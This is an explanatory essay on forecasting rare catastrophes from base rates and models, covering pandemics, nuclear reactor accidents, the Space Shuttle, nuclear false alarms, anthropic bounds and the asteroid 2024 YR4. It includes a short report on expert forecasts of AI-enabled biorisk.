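The new interval is no wider in this sense, and the largest remaining uncertainty is the number of outbreaks. Because the paper holds the intensity curve fixed, the recurrence time rises from 181 years around 1918 to 879 years today only because the dataset records fewer outbreaks. Dividing the two yearly chances by 0.35% gives about three outbreaks every two years around 1918 and one every three years in 2000–2019. Yet the paper cites research showing that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940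 and 2000, and it treats a tripling of today's rate as plausible. That would cut the recurrence time from 879 years to 292. Both trends may be real if health services now stop more outbreaks while they are small, but a forecaster has to decide which one to project.

Other researchers get much higher rates. Fan and colleagues cite a model built for insurers, in which an influenza pandemic on the scale of 1918 has a yearly chance of 0.5% to 1.0%, and an earlier estimate with a return time of 100 to 200 years. Their own estimate is similar. It is odd that the rate for influenza alone should be several times the rate for all diseases together. Part of the explanation is that "the scale of 1918" has two meanings. The earlier estimate is for a pandemic that would have killed 21 to 33 million people in 2015, less than half a percent of the world's population. Marani and colleagues estimate the rate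 of one that kills the same share of people per year as in 1918, which today would mean more than 40 million deaths a year. Before comparing two recurrence times, a reader needs to check that they are for the same event.

### Whether influenza pandemics are memoryless

All these conversions assume that the yearly chance of a pandemic doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. Hill, Tildesley and House (2017) tested this assumption for influenza in *Evidence for history-dependence of influenza pandemic emergence*. One reason to doubt it is that a strain may need time to accumulate several mutations before it can cause a pandemic. Another is that a population loses immunity as older people die and children are born who have never been exposed to the old strain.

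The first difficulty was deciding which events to count, since virologists have confirmed only the pandemics after 1900. Historians agree on some of the earlier ones and dispute others. Hill and colleagues drew up three histories, all beginning in 1729 and ending in 2009:

- Timeline A has only the pandemics on which their sources agree, with waits of 52, 49, 59, 29, 39, 11 and 41 years.
- Timeline B adds five disputed ones, in 1761, 1788, 1800, 1847 and 1857.
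- Timeline C also adds 1732, which may have been a late return of the 1729 pandemic, and 1977, when an old strain reappeared, probably through human error or some other human cause.

They then compared two models of the waits. In the memoryless one, waits follow an exponential distribution and the hazard rate is constant. In the history-dependent one, they follow a gamma distribution,

f(t) = λ^κ t^(κ−1) e^(−λt) / Γ(κ),

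where Γ(κ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If κ is a whole number, this is the wait until κ separate steps have happened, each of them memoryless with rate λ. With κ = 1 it is the exponential model again. With κ above 1 the hazard starts at zero just after a pandemic and climbs towards λ.

With so few waits between pandemics, the answer depends partly on what one believes about κ beforehand. The paper uses three starting assumptions. "Not clockwork" treats every value from 0 to 25 as equally likely. The two "mechanistic" assumptions have an average of 4, which laboratory work on mutations suggested, and differ in how closely their values cluster around it. The table gives the resulting probability that pandemics are history-dependent. It also gives the share of simulations under the "not clockwork" assumption that had two or fewer pandemics in 2010–2110.

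| History | Average wait | Not clockwork | Weakly mechanistic | Strongly mechanistic | Two or fewer pandemics, 2010–2110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (7 waits) | 40 years | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 62% |
| B (12 waits) | 23 years | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 13% |
| C (14 waits) | 20 years | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 11% |

History dependence is the more probable hypothesis in eight of the nine cases, but often not by much. A probability of 0.70 is odds of a little over two to one. The highest probabilities come from the mechanistic assumptions, which already give more weight to κ above 1. The nine cases also share most of their data, so their results are far from independent.

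As a check, Hill and colleagues ran the same analysis on Ebola. Its outbreaks have been too small to leave whole populations immune, so there is little reason to expect one to delay the next. The researchers found a probability of 0.95 for the memoryless model. The method can therefore identify a memoryless process given enough data, but seven waits may not be enough.

Suppose history dependence is real, with κ = 4 and an average wait of 40 years. Under this gamma model, the yearly hazard would be about 1.6% now, 17 years after the last influenza pandemic, and 5.9% after 60 years. In a memoryless process it would be 2.5% every year. The middle 80% of waits would run from 17 to 67 years under the gamma model, compared with 4 to 92 years in the memoryless process. History dependence would therefore help forecast the date, but the range would still span 50 years.

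The choice of timeline matters more. The share of simulations with two or fewer pandemics in the century fell from 62% with Timeline A to 13% with B and 11% with C. A simple memoryless process with the same average waits between pandemics would give 54%, 20% and 12%, so nearly all of the difference comes from deciding which outbreaks of the 18th and 19th centuries were pandemics. Statistical technique cannot settle that, but Hill and colleagues hope that genetic material from old remains will settle some of the disputed cases.

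### A risk score without a date

Counting past pandemics does not show which virus will cause the next one, so health agencies look at the viruses now circulating in animals. *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes a scoring system that the agency developed with outside influenza experts. Experts use it to assess the risk that a virus will come to spread easily between people and, if it does, the risk that it will seriously harm public health.

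They score the virus on ten elements, such as how often people have caught it, how severe the illness is, and how much immunity the population has. The weight of each element depends on the question. Human infections count most towards emergence, and severity of illness counts most towards impact. The weighted scores give each question a total between 1 and 10. A total below 4 is "low", 4 to 7.9 is "moderate", and 8 or above is "high".

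Neither total is a probability, and neither covers a specific period. A virus with an emergence score of 6 could cause a pandemic next winter or keep that score for decades without causing one. CDC (2024), in an assessment of one bird flu virus, calls the system "an evaluative tool, not a predictive tool". The system is mainly used to decide which viruses to develop vaccines against first, which requires only a ranking.

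Turning the scores into yearly chances would require a record of scored viruses, including some that later caused pandemics. No such record exists, because the CDC began work on the system in 2010, the year after the last influenza pandemic started. Nobody therefore knows what score a virus gets shortly before it causes a pandemic. Each score also covers only one virus, whereas the date of the next pandemic depends on all of them, including those nobody has sampled.

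### Forecasts about H5N1

H5N1 bird flu shows how far forecasters still are from being able to date a pandemic. According to CDC's *Results of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* (2025), two recent H5N1 viruses scored "moderate", much as earlier ones had. On the prediction site Metaculus, a group of 25 forecasters answering *Will an H5 virus receive an "emergence" risk rating categorized as "high"...* (2024) put the chance of a "high" emergence rating before 2026 at 6%. That forecast has a deadline and can be checked, but it predicts the rating a panel of experts would give, not whether a pandemic would happen.

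Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026) quotes the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control on five human bird flu cases in Washington and Oregon in October and November 2026, at least four of them in dairy workers. One patient, who had other health conditions, died. Health authorities found no new cases among the patients' close contacts. Gray (2026), in *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms*, reported experts' warnings that the overlap with seasonal flu could increase the risk of a virus that spreads between people, again without a probability.

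The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) wrote in *How to Cause a Bird Flu Pandemic* that H5N1 could become capable of causing a pandemic tomorrow or might never spread widely in humans, and that nobody can predict which. In the same essay, Rasmussen wrote that the risk "has never been higher", because every human infection gives the virus another opportunity to adapt. Both claims can be true, because we can know that more infections raise the risk without knowing the chance that a single infection leads to a pandemic. A yearly risk that rose from 0.01% to 0.1% would fit the second claim, and so would one that rose from 1% to 10%. On 4 December, Rasmussen added in *Bird Flu Pandemic Risk Dumpster Fire* that there were reports of uncounted cases among farm workers in Yakima County, Washington, which would mean that the number of infections is uncertain too.

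Rasmussen also estimates that a bird flu pandemic would kill more than 150 million people if the virus stayed as deadly as it is now. This is an estimate of the death toll given that a pandemic happens, and it depends heavily on the assumption about deadliness.

A forecaster can start from base rates. The three histories of Hill and colleagues imply a yearly chance of 2.5% to 5% for an influenza pandemic of any severity and from any strain. For a pandemic like that of 1918, the estimates run from about 0.1% to 1%, depending on the definition. H5N1 is only one of the possible causes, so there is reason to estimate a lower chance for a pandemic from that strain. But it is spreading among cattle and infecting people, which is a reason to raise the estimate, and how far to raise it is a matter of judgement.

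### Human-caused epidemics, and a test that AI passed early

There is almost no base rate for epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. The 1977 influenza is the only likely case in the three histories, and Hill and colleagues include it in just one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports the results.

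The researchers asked experts and superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then asked how likely it would be if AI reached various levels of skill. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of practical problem-solving, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

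They also asked when AI would reach that level. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent expected this after 2030. When the institute and a partner organisation ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. The forecasters readily accepted that AI could do it eventually, but their median forecast was off by more than five years on an event that was at most a few months away.

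By the experts' own figures, the early result should have raised forecasters' estimate of the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, but some evidence suggests that it did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 superforecasters and experts that the institute began planning in August 2025, after AI had passed the test. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also covered epidemics that did $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were a different group, and some may not have known about the test result. Forecasters may also find a test result more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model has passed the test and nothing terrible has followed.

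In this second study, forecasters overestimated how many beginners could complete a set of laboratory tasks, with or without help from AI. In a trial with 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with a median forecast of 27%. Without AI, 6.6% succeeded, compared with a forecast of 12%. Virologists overestimated the most, with median forecasts of 40% with AI and 30% without. Forecasters had expected AI to reach a test score later than it did, but they overestimated how much AI of that period would help a beginner in a laboratory, so moving every forecast date earlier would not correct both errors.

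After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a large epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but individual forecasts varied widely. In the first round, a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. By comparison, Marani and colleagues, who had 395 epidemics to count, were wrong by a factor of about two.

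## Estimating a rate from few or no past events, with accidents as the case

In the mid-1970s, American nuclear engineers had to estimate the likelihood of the accident that worried them most, a meltdown. Commercial reactors of the types then in use had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and none had melted its fuel.

### What a clean record can show

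A record with no accidents still sets an upper limit on the plausible accident rate. If the chance of a meltdown is p per reactor-year, the chance of none in n reactor-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, the limit is 1.5% per reactor-year, or one in 67. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no meltdowns would be less than 5%. This limit is still high. The United States expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, and at 1.5% a year each, they would average three meltdowns every two years.

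For a best guess, the oldest tool is the rule of succession, which Laplace introduced in the 18th century while working out the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that, before any data come in, every value of the chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s events in n trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no meltdowns in 200 reactor-years, this gives one in 202, or about 0.5%. (Forecasters also apply the rule to technologies that nobody has invented yet.)

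The formula works as if the forecaster had already seen two imaginary trials, one of them with a meltdown. Other starting assumptions, or priors, amount to other imaginary records. If the imaginary record has a events in m trials, the estimate becomes (s + a)/(n + m), and with so little real data the imaginary record largely decides the answer:

| Imaginary record | Estimate after 200 clean reactor-years | Estimate if there had been one meltdown |
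|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 2 trials (Laplace) | 1 in 202 | 1 in 101 |
| ½ event in 1 trial (Jeffreys, a common alternative) | 1 in 402 | 1 in 134 |
| 1 event in 1,000 trials | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 600 |
| 1 event in 20,000 trials | 1 in 20,200 | 1 in 10,100 |

The estimates in the middle column differ by a factor of 100, although they use the same data. Laplace's assumption is also strange for reactors, because it implies a 50% chance that the first reactor melts down in its first year.

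Observing one event narrows the estimate of a rate less than people expect. With one meltdown in 200 reactor-years, a standard 90% interval for the rate would run from one meltdown per 3,900 reactor-years to one per 42.

### Building a rate from parts

Regulators believed that reactors were much safer than an accident-free record could show. Their estimate was one major accident per million reactor-years, which *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces to the 1950s, when it rested partly on a poll of experts. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three million reactor-years without a major accident. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to calculate the rate instead. One method gave an upper limit of one in 500 per year, and another gave a range from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion.

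Meltdowns are rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for their failures to be counted. A fault tree uses those counts to estimate how often a whole system fails. Bell Labs developed the method in 1962 for the US missile programme. The analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as "emergency cooling fails", and works backwards through everything that could cause it. If several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small.

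Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both draw water through one valve. Each pump fails to start one time in 100, and the valve sticks one time in 10,000. The system fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks:

(1/100 × 1/100) + 1/10,000 = 2 in 10,000.

An event tree runs in the other direction, from a first failure forwards. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that if the core melts, the containment building fails one time in ten. The tree then has three branches:

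| After the pipe breaks | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | No meltdown | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | Meltdown, little release | About 1 in 5.6 million |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | Meltdown and release | 1 in 50 million |

An analyst can calculate these figures even if no meltdown has ever happened. But the multiplication is valid only if the two pumps fail independently, and the tree covers only the failures the analyst thought of.

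Failures are often not independent. A flood, a fire, a bad batch of parts or a careless maintenance crew can disable both pumps at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If a tenth of pump failures are of this kind, the chance that both pumps fail rises from one in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and cooling fails about six times as often as first calculated. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the same cause would disable it too. Wellock describes a dispute over such an estimate. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion. AEC staff thought that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts, and a shared manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

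Leaving out a scenario can matter even more. Suppose the operators misread their instruments and switch off the pumps in one of every 100 pipe breaks. Cooling then fails more than 50 times as often as in the first calculation, even if every number in the original tree was right.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a full calculation for American power reactors. The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, used event trees to trace thousands of possible accident paths and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. It put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors, and gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either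 way. It conceded that there was "no way of proving" that it had considered every important accident sequence, but judged it unlikely that it had missed one.

This was bad news inside the AEC. Before the fault-tree work was done, Rasmussen had told the commissioners to expect about one in a million. According to Wellock, the fault trees also showed that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than from the giant pipe breaks that regulators had designed against.

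Public criticism focused on the executive summary, which compared a calculated risk from reactors with well-measured risks such as plane crashes. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were "greatly understated", partly because the study had no good way to quantify common-cause failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. It kept the method, mainly for comparing one design or accident sequence with another. The consultancy Science Applications argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* that the study's figure was most likely 12 times too high, which would put the true rate near one in 240,000.

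The commission issued its statement on 18 January 1979. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant through a small leak, its operators misjudged what was happening, and part of the core melted. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

The world's power reactors had run for about 20,200 reactor-years by the end of 2024, according to the UN's nuclear agency (IAEA, 2025). They had three core-melt accidents in that time, or one per 6,700 reactor-years. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting melted cores instead of accidents gives one per 4,000. If the study's figure of one in 20,000 had been right for all the world's reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 8%. The record therefore suggests that the figure was too low but doesn't rule it out. If the rate had been one in 240,000, the chance would have been about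 one in 10,000.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, examined the cause of each accident and counted only Fukushima as a known kind of risk. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked the instruments to diagnose the problem, and at Chernobyl the operators took harmful actions of a type that analysts did not yet model. One accident from known causes in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's estimate, and the omitted causes account for the excess accidents. They concluded that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the calculated one. The upper figure comes from two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years, and stopping a count soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate.

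The study was much less accurate about the size of accidents. The costliest accident it considered would cause $14 billion of damage, or about $60 billion in 2013 dollars, and was given a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates that Fukushima cost about $166 billion. That figure includes items the study left out, such as damage to the plant itself, but this difference is unlikely to explain why such a large accident happened so soon.

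### Counting accidents instead

Wheatley and colleagues estimated the risk from past accidents rather than from a model of a reactor. They collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities of every kind, including mines and fuel plants, from 1946 to 2014. An accident counted if it killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. There have been too few meltdowns to estimate a rate from them alone, but there are enough smaller accidents to fit a curve and extend it to the large ones.

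Accidents costing more than $20 million happen at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor-year, or about one a year worldwide. Their costs have a very heavy tail, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database. The team multiplied the rate by the share of accidents in the tail, much as Marani and colleagues did for epidemics. This gave a recurrence time of 75 years for an accident as costly as Fukushima, and a 50% chance of one within about 50 years. They warn of "tremendous estimation uncertainty", and they had to adjust the steepness of the far end of the curve based on about five events.

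Some nuclear experts reject estimating accident rates from past accidents, because no two reactors are identical and the industry changes its designs and procedures after each bad accident. The next accident therefore happens in a different population of reactors. Three Mile Island led to full-scale control-room simulators for individual plants, and Fukushima led to designs that can remove heat for longer without mains power. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers still find stable patterns, even though their clients also learn from accidents.

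Forecasters can check whether the pattern is stable, and here it was only partly stable. The number of accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s until about the time of Chernobyl and then levelled off. The median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. The team therefore used only accidents since 1980 for the cost curve and a recent rate for the frequency. Correcting for the number of reactors also matters, because uncorrected counts make the early industry look the safest. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted 0.55 civil nuclear incidents a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year from then until Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 a year since.

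Pooling is most defensible for a question about the whole world's reactors, such as whether there will be another Fukushima somewhere by 2060. It is much less useful for judging one plant, because accident rates differ by up to a factor of three between regions and the average leaves out differences in design that only an engineering model can represent. Defenders of such models add that many deliberately exclude earthquakes, floods and other outside causes, so it is unfair to compare their totals with the full accident record. That is a fair defence of the method, but it also means nobody should quote those totals as the risk of an accident.

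### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers had a more extreme belief in their machine than the AEC had in its reactors. After the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing seven people, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission of inquiry. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while management put it at one in 100,000. The second figure would allow a launch every day for nearly 300 years with one expected loss. (A NASA director later remembered the official figure differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, it was one in 10,000.)

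The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, a base rate of about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below one in 100. Management disregarded the earlier flights because they had carried no crew.

*Challenger* was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight. The 24 safe flights before it gave little reason to prefer management's risk estimate of one in 100,000 per flight over the engineers' estimate of one in 100, since a vehicle with a one-in-100 risk survives 24 flights 79% of the time. A forecaster who had given management's figure a 99% chance of being right and the engineers' figure 1% should have raised the engineers' to 89% after the accident. A forecaster who was certain of management's figure would have had to attribute the loss to bad luck.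 When data are scarce, allowing a small probability that the central estimate is badly wrong improves a forecast more than refining that estimate.

Feynman's estimate for the shuttle's main engines shows how much a failure rate depends on the part of the record used. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so the whole record gives one serious failure per engine every 31 flights, and the second half gives one every 83. Feynman assumed that engineers had fixed most of the known faults and allowed for one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. This gave a chance of one in 500 per engine per flight, before adding the risk from known problems that were still unsolved.

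NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two vehicles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. That is one loss in 68 flights, close to the engineers' estimate. But this is an average, and the risk changed greatly over the program. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) applied NASA's final risk model, which included everything the agency had learned in 30 years, to the vehicle as it was at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues give the result for the first flight as one in 12. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents. It sometimes rose, as when NASA changed how it applied the foam on the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the vehicle.

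If the early risk was one in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 12%, so NASA had been lucky. The hindsight figure may be somewhat too high, because it draws on knowledge of which faults had proved fatal. The Shuttle programme manager, John Shannon, said in an interview reproduced by collectSPACE that "there was no way to know at the time". That is true of the specific faults but less true of the overall risk, which an early analysis by Weatherwax had put at one in 35. The safety officer's count pointed the same way.

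Benjamin and colleagues tried to turn this history into a correction. For several systems they compared the total early risk with the part that came from known causes:

| System | Total early risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 |
| Nuclear reactors in 1975 | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle before its 25th flight | About 5 |
| US Atlas rocket | About 3 |
| US Delta rocket, developed from the older Thor | About 1 |

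The ratio is highest for systems that engineers built in a hurry and lowest for the one they based on proven parts. These are only five cases, and deciding which risks counted as known required judgment. Still, an analyst who has calculated a risk for a new and complex machine has some reason to multiply it by between 3 and 10. The total risk of a new launch vehicle had typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each hidden fault after it appeared. This way of reducing risk is not available for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

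### Near misses and accidental nuclear war

When a catastrophe has never happened, analysts often count near misses. *Challenger* was lost because hot gas burned through a rubber O-ring seal in a booster rocket. Gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights too, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. Officials took these near misses as proof of safety. They claimed a safety factor of three because a ring in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman, who saw the erosion as a warning, replied that there was no safety factor because the designers had not expected any erosion, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

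Nuclear false alarms can also be counted either as occasions when war could have started or as occasions when the safeguards worked. In November 1979, a training exercise got into the live US warning system and appeared as a Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false.

To turn such events into a yearly risk, analysts use a short event tree:

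yearly chance of accidental war = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a war.

Historians can estimate the first factor, the yearly rate of near misses, although secrecy hides some cases and people disagree about what counts. The only data on the second, the chance that a near miss leads to war, is that none has so far. If we estimate that chance with the rule of succession, the number of near misses almost cancels out of the yearly risk. With 5 near misses and no war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the rule gives a one-in-7 chance per near miss and a yearly risk of 5/77 × 1/7, or 0.9%. With 50 near misses, it gives one in 52 and a yearly risk of 1.2%. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 3/77, or 3.9% a year, however many near misses there were. A longer list of close calls therefore does little to raise the estimate without separate evidence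 about how close they were.

Evidence of how people would respond to a false alarm they believed is hard to get. Officers in an exercise usually know that it is an exercise, so their behaviour does not show what they would do if they thought the alarm was real. Governments change their procedures after a bad scare, so the old cases come from a system that no longer exists. The chance that leaders would act on an alarm also depends on the political situation, which affects everyone involved at once. Suppose one false alarm occurs each year, and leaders would act on it one time in 10,000 in calm periods but one time in 100 during a crisis. If crises take up 2% of the time, they contribute about two thirds of the risk, yet nearly all the alarms on record will come from calm periods. Because the chance is unknown and changes from one alarm to the next, Hellman's comparison of each false alert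 to another pull of the trigger in Russian roulette cannot be used to calculate the risk.

### When survival is the only record

All these methods assume that someone would be there to record the catastrophe. If a reactor had melted in the first 200 reactor-years, engineers would have known, so the absence of meltdowns was evidence about their rate. But if a catastrophe kills every possible observer, everyone who looks back must find that their own planet has escaped so far, however common such catastrophes are. We therefore can't use the rule of three to infer from life's nearly 4 billion years on Earth that events that sterilise the planet are very rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that our survival does not seem to exclude a universe in which the typical region is sterilised every 10,000 years and Earth has been extremely lucky.

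The effect is strongest for events that nobody would survive. Most people would probably survive another Fukushima, and many would survive most nuclear wars, so the absence of those events is still evidence about their rate.

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that does not depend on our own survival. The other planets in the solar system have not collapsed into black holes or turned into strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. These observations limit the rate of most of the exotic disasters raised as dangers of particle colliders. They do not limit the rate of vacuum decay, in which space drops into a lower energy state, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

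For vacuum decay they used the date of Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes strike a region of space at random, once every τ years on average, the region is still intact at time t with probability e^(−t/τ). The formation dates that observers find for their planets should then follow

f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ),

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form. If τ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early, and Earth formed late. From this they calculated with 95% confidence that τ is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion. Their collider figure of less than one in a trillion a year also assumes that cosmic rays cause the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do.

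The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that the factor e^(−t/τ) is wrong for most catastrophes. An asteroid, for example, can destroy a planet only after the planet forms. Whether a planet forms early or late, it must survive for the same length of time, a few billion years, before observers evolve. Its chance of surviving that long is therefore the same, and its formation date is no evidence about τ. The factor is right only if a catastrophe before the planet formed would also have prevented it from forming.

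Kent is right about asteroids, black holes and strange matter. But vacuum decay plausibly meets the condition, since a region that had already decayed would not go on to form habitable planets. Tegmark and Bostrom also needed the argument most for vacuum decay, because they had separate evidence on the other catastrophes from planets, stars and direct measurement. They were wrong to claim one bound for every natural catastrophe, but their bound on vacuum decay may still hold.

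Kent's objection to the collider figure is more serious. On the most cautious assumptions, the physicists' own report showed only that colliders were 10 times safer than nature, not 1,000 times. That raises the upper bound on the annual risk from one in a trillion to one in 10 billion. With the 6 billion people then alive, the expected toll at that bound rises from 0.006 deaths a year to 0.6. Kent also disputed that a risk of one in a trillion was "reassuringly small", because the loss would include all future generations.

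Tegmark and Bostrom's bound covers only dangers that are unrelated to human activity or that nature produces more often than people do. They explicitly exclude nuclear war and engineered microbes. Those dangers are decades old at most, and astronomers can't find a record of them on distant planets or old stars.

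## When the date can be narrowed

A yearly rate gives an average wait, and for a memoryless process nobody can do better than that. To narrow the date, a forecaster needs something that looks different when the event is close. The most useful case is a quantity that moves towards a threshold:

time left = (threshold − present level) / speed.

If the water in a reservoir is six metres below the top of the dam and rises two metres a day, it will overflow in three days. An observer who doesn't know the height of the dam can't work out the day, however precisely they measure the water. Asteroids, faults and foreshocks differ mainly in how much scientists know about the distance left to the threshold and the rate of approach.

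### An asteroid with a known date

In December 2024 a survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. Monitoring centres soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. A count of asteroids would have given only a rate, which is about one impact every 900 years for asteroids at least that wide, according to a formula in D'Abramo (2010), *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*. But astronomers can calculate the motion of a single asteroid. The path of 2024 YR4 comes close to Earth's orbit at one place, and a collision is possible only if both bodies are there at the same moment. So astronomers knew when an impact would happen if it did, but not whether it would. Seismologists have the opposite problem with the San Andreas fault, where they know a large earthquake will happen but not when.

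NASA's estimate of the impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 was 1.2% in January 2025, 2.3% on 7 February and 3.1% on 18 February, according to The Washington Times (2025). During this rise, a full moon stopped observations for about a week, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026). When observations resumed, the asteroid was so faint that astronomers needed some of the largest telescopes on Earth. Their new measurements halved the probability in a day. By 25 February the probability was 0.001%, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

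The European Space Agency (ESA) describes this rise and fall as the usual pattern. At first astronomers know the asteroid's path only roughly, so its possible positions on the impact date cover a wide region. The probability of impact is the share of those possibilities in which it hits Earth. New observations shrink the region, and while Earth is still inside, it takes up a larger share and the probability rises. Usually the region later shrinks enough to exclude Earth, and the probability drops to almost zero.

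A later scare about the Moon gives a numerical example. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the asteroid about a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon after astronomers had ruled out an impact with Earth. The positions used here come from *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026). The best estimate of the asteroid's position along the relevant line was −269,000 km, with a standard error of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if its true position was between −260,500 and −257,870 km. If the errors follow a normal curve, the chance of that is 4.2%, close to the published figure. The table holds the best estimate constant and varies only the standard error.

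| Standard error | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 46,000 km | 2.2% |
| 23,000 km (the actual figure) | 4.2% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

In this example, the best estimate was always a miss, but better measurements tripled the estimated risk before removing it. In reality, the question was settled in one step, when the James Webb Space Telescope photographed the asteroid in February 2026. The observations cut the standard error to 720 km and moved the best estimate to −280,610 km, which is 28 standard errors from the nearest value that would mean an impact. De Wit and colleagues can now predict the time of the asteroid's closest pass by the Moon to within about 50 seconds, more than six years ahead.

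A rising impact probability is no reason to expect a further rise. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 3 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will hit Earth, and the probability for the other 97 will drop to zero. The average of those outcomes is still 3%, so the fact that most of these probabilities fall to zero is no reason to discount the figure either. Some asteroids do hit Earth, as 2008 TC3 did the day after its discovery.

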